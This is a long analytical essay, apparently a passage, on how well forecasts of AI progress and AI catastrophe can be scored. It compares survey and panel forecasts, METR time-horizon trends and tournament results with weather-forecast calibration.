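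Revenue was the worst miss, partly because of outdated data. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters assumed in their written reasons that it would double or triple.

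The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, but three questions about one company's decisions are weak evidence of forecasting skill.

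AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on January 25. Its questions cover events through the end of the year, so nobody can fully score the answers before January 2027.

### A panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a more ambitious attempt to build a record. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, started it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people roughly every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. It also has 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

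In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this, and the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

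The experts may have underestimated progress because they used an out-of-date growth rate. In the first published trend, task lengths doubled about every seven months. Someone who started from 1.5 hours in late April and applied that rate would have expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the experts' median. But the recent rate was closer to a doubling every 3.5 months, which gives 7.9 hours. We don't know that the experts did this calculation, and some of them may have expected a slowdown. If they did use the older rate, their error was similar to that of the seasonal outlooks that started from the climate of 1961–90.

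The same experts' median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the length of tasks AI could complete kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, AI would reach that level around October 2026.

The panel had underestimated progress before. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

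One reader pointed out that the LiveCodeBench test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and each extra problem adds almost seven points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added just two problems to those that AI models had already solved. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by a few problems rather than four years of progress.

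Early results can also make forecasters look too cautious. A forecast of the best score in 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, but it can't prove too high until December 31. The forecasts settled before then will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the panel's forecasts are right on average. This problem also affects the two examples above, though a year-end forecast that is nearly exceeded in the week people make it is hard to defend.

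In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search and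 credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, and a forecast of 81% scores 0.04. But these scores ignore timing, and the event came in the second year of a fifteen-year window. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly, they would have given each year a 4% chance, and most of them probably thought the later years were more likely. So the median expert should have been quite surprised by the timing, though events with a 4% chance do happen. If no problem had been solved, we would have had to wait until 2040 to count that against the people who gave 81%.

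### One year is one lesson, or a few

The 2025 AI Digest survey had 11 questions, while a weather office makes 2,000 or more rain forecasts a year. Forecasters in the survey waited about a year for most of the answers, and by then they may well have forgotten why they chose their numbers. LEAP surveys its panel far more often, which lets people revise their forecasts, but they don't learn the outcomes any sooner.

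The 11 questions also aren't 11 separate lessons. A single new training method can raise scores in math, programming and computer use together, and Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks are strongly correlated across models. Suppose any two of a forecaster's errors have a correlation of *r*. Then *n* questions tell us about as much about the forecaster's average bias as this many independent ones:

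*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 11 questions | 20 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the outcomes of a year's questions have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, 20 questions provide about as much information as four independent ones, and increasing the number to 200 adds less than one more. Substantially more information can only come from more years of forecasts. Telling reliably whether someone who says 80% should be saying 70% requires about 200 independent cases, which would take 50 years to collect at four a year.

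The true correlation between the forecast errors is unknown, and it may be lower than the correlation between the benchmarks themselves suggests. In 2025 the errors were only partly in the same direction. The median forecast was too low for Cybench and OSWorld, too high for SWE-Bench Verified and about right for the other two. Errors in rain forecasts are also correlated, since one wet week can make a dozen forecasts wrong, but weather forecasters get new results every week.

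A good result in one year is therefore weak evidence of skill. Staff of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in 2025. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress. On the benchmark questions, people who expected very capable AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on average than people who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

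### Deciding what happened

AI benchmarks ought to be easier to score than tornadoes, because a computer can mark most of the answers. In practice, the people who settled the 2025 questions ran into trouble with several of them:

- OpenAI removed "persuasion" from its list of risks in April 2025. Forecasters had given a 40% chance that its rating would rise, and nobody can now say whether they were right.
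- Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's makers had also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.
- The RE-Bench result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from other companies might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.
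- The starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3, and the final one came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, not 24%.

None of these problems invalidates the survey, but together they matter when forecasts miss by only a few points. Some also involve companies with a stake in the answer. OpenAI decides its own risk ratings, and companies choose which benchmark scores to announce. Several forecasters expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous, but this turned out to be a poor reason to forecast a low score.

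Predictions without probabilities leave even more to the grader's judgment. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) counted as correct an earlier prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, because the model Kimi K3 had led a web development ranking in July. The report noted that the lead was on one task and not overall, so a stricter grader could have called the prediction partly correct.

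Some of LEAP's questions can't be settled by measurement, so the panel itself will decide the answers. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

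A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and the second sees a 23% chance. The St. Louis rain forecasters had much the same trouble distinguishing the share of a city that gets wet from the chance of rain somewhere in it.

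Within weeks, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author still defended the original reading in a reply, arguing that researchers often use a crowd's later judgment to settle questions that have no better answer, which lets them reward accuracy. This defense has some merit, because the expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid". But most readers would take "a 23% chance of rapid progress" to mean something else.

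The post's other criticism was that even the slow scenario described fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less could still only choose "slow", and reading three scenarios of progress may have led them to expect more. The report's author replied that the wording "best match" covers such panelists, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true. If experts disagree that much about what AI can do today, they may not agree in 2030 about what happened.

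In 2026 the institute improved this kind of question by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, a commercial system would have to beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert said 80%. Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, this figure is a real probability and avoids the confusion over vote shares. But the forecasters will still be voting on the outcome of their own forecasts, whereas a rain gauge measures rainfall independently of the forecaster. The panel is also due to last only three years, while the question runs until 2100.

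### Trend lines as guidance

Weather forecasters start from computer guidance. The nearest equivalent for AI is a trend line, and the most widely used one is METR's. The Transformer article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for how its success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

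chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *H*, so *H* is called the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*H*)^*b* is one quarter. If *b* is 1, a model that completes 50% of 12-hour tasks should complete 80% of 3-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, and an AI can do better on some tasks of that length than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

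METR found that an exponential curve fits the growth of these horizons much better than a straight line does. That makes forecasting look easy, since one only has to extend the line. But the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, which keeps changing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a later post, put it at 3.5 months. In late November 2025, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. These are the horizons that each rate would give 13 months later:

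| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 135 days | 38 hours |
| 3.5 months | 66 hours |

All three are reasonable readings of the record, and the highest is more than three times the lowest. A physical weather model uses equations that will still hold next year, even in a record storm. But the trend line doesn't include chips, research staff or money, so it can't show when one of them will run short or when somebody will find a better method.

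Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI started improving faster in 2024, when companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Anyone who had extended the older trend would have underestimated progress from then on. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

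Weather statisticians can use thousands of a model's old forecasts to correct its habitual errors. The METR trend has been public only since March 2025, so there are hardly any old year-ahead forecasts to correct it with. A trend line still gives AI forecasters a sensible middle estimate, but it helps them much less in deciding how wide their ranges should be.

Time horizons are also an uncertain unit of AI progress, because a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier for the models than tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although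 both are tenfold increases.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, although some are estimates or come from only a few people. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or more than one doubling. Such an error would affect forecasts of when AI will pass eight hours more than forecasts of the growth rate.

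### Benchmarks that fill up

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once AI can do nearly everything on it. The benchmark is then no longer useful, whereas a rain gauge works as well after 50 years as it did when new.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while nearly all the tasks are too hard, then quickly in the middle, and leveling off near the top. On the simplest such curve, going from 5% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 95%, and the last few points take longer still. Some forecasters reasoned that SWE-Bench Verified was on the steep part at 72% and would soon be close to 90%. Scores stopped at 80.9%, even though AI models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. So forecasters have to guess where scores will level off as well as how fast they are rising. On RE-Bench, some people forecast averages above 1.82, roughly the highest score thought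 possible.

In early 2026, METR's tasks started to become too easy to measure the best models well. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about a year of progress if horizons double every 3.5 months. The uncertainty in a single measurement was therefore about as large as the change that a year-ahead forecaster was trying to predict. By May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The panel's question about 80% success was a wiser choice, because 80% horizons are much shorter and METR could still measure them.

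METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the new set, published in November 2026, the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. But changing the tasks, like changing the threshold for rain, means that last year's record no longer applies. AI forecasters face that problem almost every year. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

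### Whether people can learn from this

The best argument that forecasters of AI can improve is that many of their mistakes were ordinary and fixable. People whose Cybench forecasts were too low often hadn't looked at the trend, and some whose SWE-Bench Verified forecasts were too low had started from an outdated score. The revenue question had an old starting figure, and the panel's 3.4 hours matches an old growth rate. Forecasters don't need a thousand cases to notice mistakes like these. The Dutch forecasters at Zierikzee also got their scores only after a year, and they did better in their second year. In the quiz experiments, most of the gain in calibration came after one session, on questions that had little in common.

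Year-ahead forecasters of AI also have scores that reward honesty, at least in principle, and an audience that can check them on AI Digest's public leaderboard. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. As with the ranked weather offices, though, someone who wants to finish first among 400 people has a better chance with a bold guess than with an honest one. When the outcomes are correlated, the boldest strategy is to bet that everything will go fast, or that everything will go slowly, and hope the year turns out that way.

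The argument against is that next year may not resemble the years people learned from, because AI companies now use AI to develop AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's investigation of how much this is speeding up work at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the evidence. But if the estimate is even roughly right, AI progress now affects its own speed, which doesn't happen with rain. In Hogarth's terms, people are learning in one setting and applying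 the lesson in another.

Skill at forecasting benchmarks may also not carry over to forecasting what AI does in the world. The 2025 forecasters were noticeably worse on revenue and public concern. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths implied by METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the trend's lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable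 Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

From a few years of making year-ahead forecasts, forecasters can probably learn to start from current data, to use the recent growth rate as well as the old one, and to give much wider ranges for revenue than for test scores. They can't yet learn whether they should say 80% when they now say 90%, or which of them is the best forecaster.

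In the meantime, forecasters are tempted to react to the latest result. Greenblatt had thought that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. When it didn't, Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. By November the horizon was about a working week, on a different set of tasks. If a working week means 40 hours, the January forecast was closer than the revised one.

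## Forecasts of human-level AI and of AI catastrophe

The AI forecasts that attract the most attention are about when machines will match people at nearly everything and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a track record on either question, whereas forecasts of next year's test scores can be checked once the scores are known.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to work out how good predictions of human-level AI should be before looking at any. They went through Shanteau's list of traits that make a task suitable for experts and found that only one, that people expect errors, clearly favored the forecasters. Most AI experts would never get feedback on their predictions. Forecasters could improve matters by breaking the problem into parts or making interim predictions, but surprisingly few had tried.

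Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when they wrote, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing power assume that human-level AI needs only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that they often gave no argument for this.

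### A finding that came from the wrong column

Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Gaps of 50 years between experts were common. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

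That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published spreadsheet doesn't record who was an expert. It has a column labeled "expert authority", which describes how a person reached their prediction, and exactly 62 entries carry that label. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date would have counted as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appear on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they must have misread the column, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

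| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ. The difference doesn't show that the experts knew more. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, thinks that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become experts in it, and that early dates are more likely to get published. Overall, it guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but still fairly informative.

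Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) repeated the original finding, despite its correction, ten years after Grace's post, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people fact-checked.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This comparison has a different weakness, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. Hardly anyone who had put human-level AI 60 years away could be in the failed group, so the failed predictions would cluster at short ranges even if forecasters did not favor them.

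Whoever counts as an expert, the predicted dates vary enormously and forecasters lack feedback. These two facts are enough to justify much of Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be far less certain about any date. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), drew similar lessons from case studies. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models were better than expert judgment.

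### Dates that keep moving

Researchers have since replaced scattered quotations with large surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median a year earlier was 2060. The forecast for the full automation of labor also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and revising a forecast after such big news is a good sign. But if one year's news can move a date by 13 years, nobody should have relied much on the earlier date. The 69-year gap between two such similar achievements is harder to defend. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which would account for some of the gap. They also report that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so many respondents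 probably had no settled estimate.

The standing expert panel gives similar dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the panel's median expert predicted 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. Superforecasters predicted 2047.

These forecasts can also change what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A forecast of an early date attracts money and talent, which may bring AI sooner. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, became a target that chip companies planned around, which probably helped it stay true. An alarming forecast might instead lead governments to slow AI down. If that forecast proves wrong, the forecaster can say the warning worked, and it will be hard to tell whether that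 is true.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most serious attempt to connect long-range forecasts with a track record. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers answered questions about events from 2024 to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

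The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts of risk from any cause. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The AI figures come from the same tournament.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
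| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts disagreed with each other even more than with the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds over months of argument, despite the bonuses.

Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

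The numbers may also depend on how people state them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 10,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, because they had thought about the topic before or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a hundred times smaller would still lower estimates by a factor of 10,000. Rain forecasters could also be confused by a definition, but their calibration tables would soon have revealed an error this large.

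*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the deadlock. Participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. We would expect this if people look for evidence that supports their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. But people with different theories should also disagree more about distant events than about near ones. Two people who expect AI's abilities to grow at slightly different rates will nearly agree about next year but disagree widely about 2100, even if both try hard to be accurate.

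### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

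| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raised all of them. If they count as a single event, they favor the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, the experts' advantages in the four rows would multiply to about 65 to 1.

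Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they expected more from new technology in general. But the two fields had different experts, so it is also possible that the AI experts knew more about AI and the climate experts knew less about costs.

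Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts that nothing will happen does well on such questions but would be useless for warning of a catastrophe, as Finley's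 critics showed with tornadoes.

### Whether the better forecasters worried more

Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' beliefs about risk by 2100. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It would have been somewhat reassuring if the best forecasters had all given AI catastrophe a low probability.

It would be a mistake to infer that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging AI risk, because a modest relationship could easily have escaped notice. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before we can rule out chance by the usual standard. Scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and that the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk was 0.3. The correlation we should expect to observe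 is

0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13

which would not count as significant. The mix of questions could hide a relationship too. Someone's forecast of the price of hydrogen may say little about their understanding of AI.

In this tournament, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on short-range questions, and they were less accurate on AI. This weakens the common argument for trusting their low estimates of risk because they are good at forecasting. The experts' better record on AI doesn't establish that their higher estimates are right either, because a person can correctly predict that AI will soon win mathematics medals and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

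Even if participants' accuracy on benchmarks had correlated with their beliefs about 2100, the correlation would have been hard to interpret. Participants from the same social circle might share both a good method for predicting benchmarks and an unfounded belief about 2100, and the method's success would not be evidence for the belief.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which is an odd thing to measure but can be scored. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

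### How long it takes to check a small probability

Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. We start out thinking that either is equally likely to be right, and we want odds of 20 to 1 before we pick one. Each year without a catastrophe favors the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years we need is

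ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

Now suppose that two rain forecasters disagree about a certain kind of day, with one saying 30% and the other 20%. Each wet day favors the first forecaster by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each dry day multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If 30% is right, the average gain per day, in logarithms, is

0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.028

and ln 20 divided by this is about 106 forecasts. The Philadelphia office gave 184 forecasts of 30% in two years, so it could have settled the matter in a little over a year.

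The main problem is that we can observe only one civilization, so each new case takes a year. The small probability matters less, since 331 is only about three times 106, and we could find out next year if we had 331 separate civilizations to observe. With only one, the comparison is meaningful only if the risk stays the same for more than three centuries. AI changes so fast that the risk probably won't stay the same for three years.

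A catastrophe would favor the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1, which is as much evidence as about 254 quiet years would provide for the other forecaster. If the catastrophe were human extinction, however, no one would be alive to use that evidence.

This breaks the scoring rule itself. The Brier score rewards honesty only if someone can collect the penalty whichever way the event turns out. After an extinction nobody can, so a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and announces *f* expects to pay only

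(1 − *p*)*f*²

which is lowest when *f* is zero, whatever *p* is. Every extinction forecast that anyone ever scores will have been too high, so a long record of such scores would make the people who said 0% look best even if the danger had been real all along.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities. They write that a government must justify limiting what people can do, and that a number is not a justification unless there is a method behind it.

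Forecasters can get a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people must always choose which cases count as similar, but they think the usual choices for AI, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, are no help in judging whether we can build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Forecasters can also calculate from a theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency and damage. No comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities in AI forecasts "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on personal judgment.

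A good track record could make up for the lack of a method, but they argue that nobody could tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one reliably scored better on the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, and about a trillion before that happened on the Brier score.

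These numbers are enormous because they come from averaging over all events. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the two forecasters agree in almost every case. For the same reason, the Weather Channel's rain bias was hard to see in its overall score, though a calibration table showed it clearly. The events that the cautious forecaster gave 1% happen about 0.5% of the time. If we look only at those events, we need about 1,900 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1. In the thought experiment, that takes about 190,000 forecasts in all. So we can detect exaggeration of small risks if we have enough such risks to check. We don't have enough for human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, even though the thought experiment proves less than they say.

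A stronger objection is that officials have to act on some estimate, even if they never write it down. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and a safeguard would certainly prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying for $1 billion if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%, but for $1 trillion only if the chance is above 10%. A government that rejects the $1 billion safeguard acts as though the chance is below 0.01%, and it has no better evidence for that than anyone has for an estimate of 3%.

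If we use the tournament's medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, as the chance of the catastrophe in this example, both lead to the same decision about each safeguard. They lead to different decisions only for safeguards that cost between $38 billion and $300 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates, as cheap safeguards do. They worry about people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, because any probability would then justify any cost. That is a reason to be careful about the size of the loss, even if the probabilities were excellent.

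Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under the essay that the risk is uncertain and so could also be high, and that policies should help in that case too. The reader has a point. The essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast that nobody has scored. Narayanan and Kapoor say they focus on reasons for overestimating the risk because people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable view about who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true.

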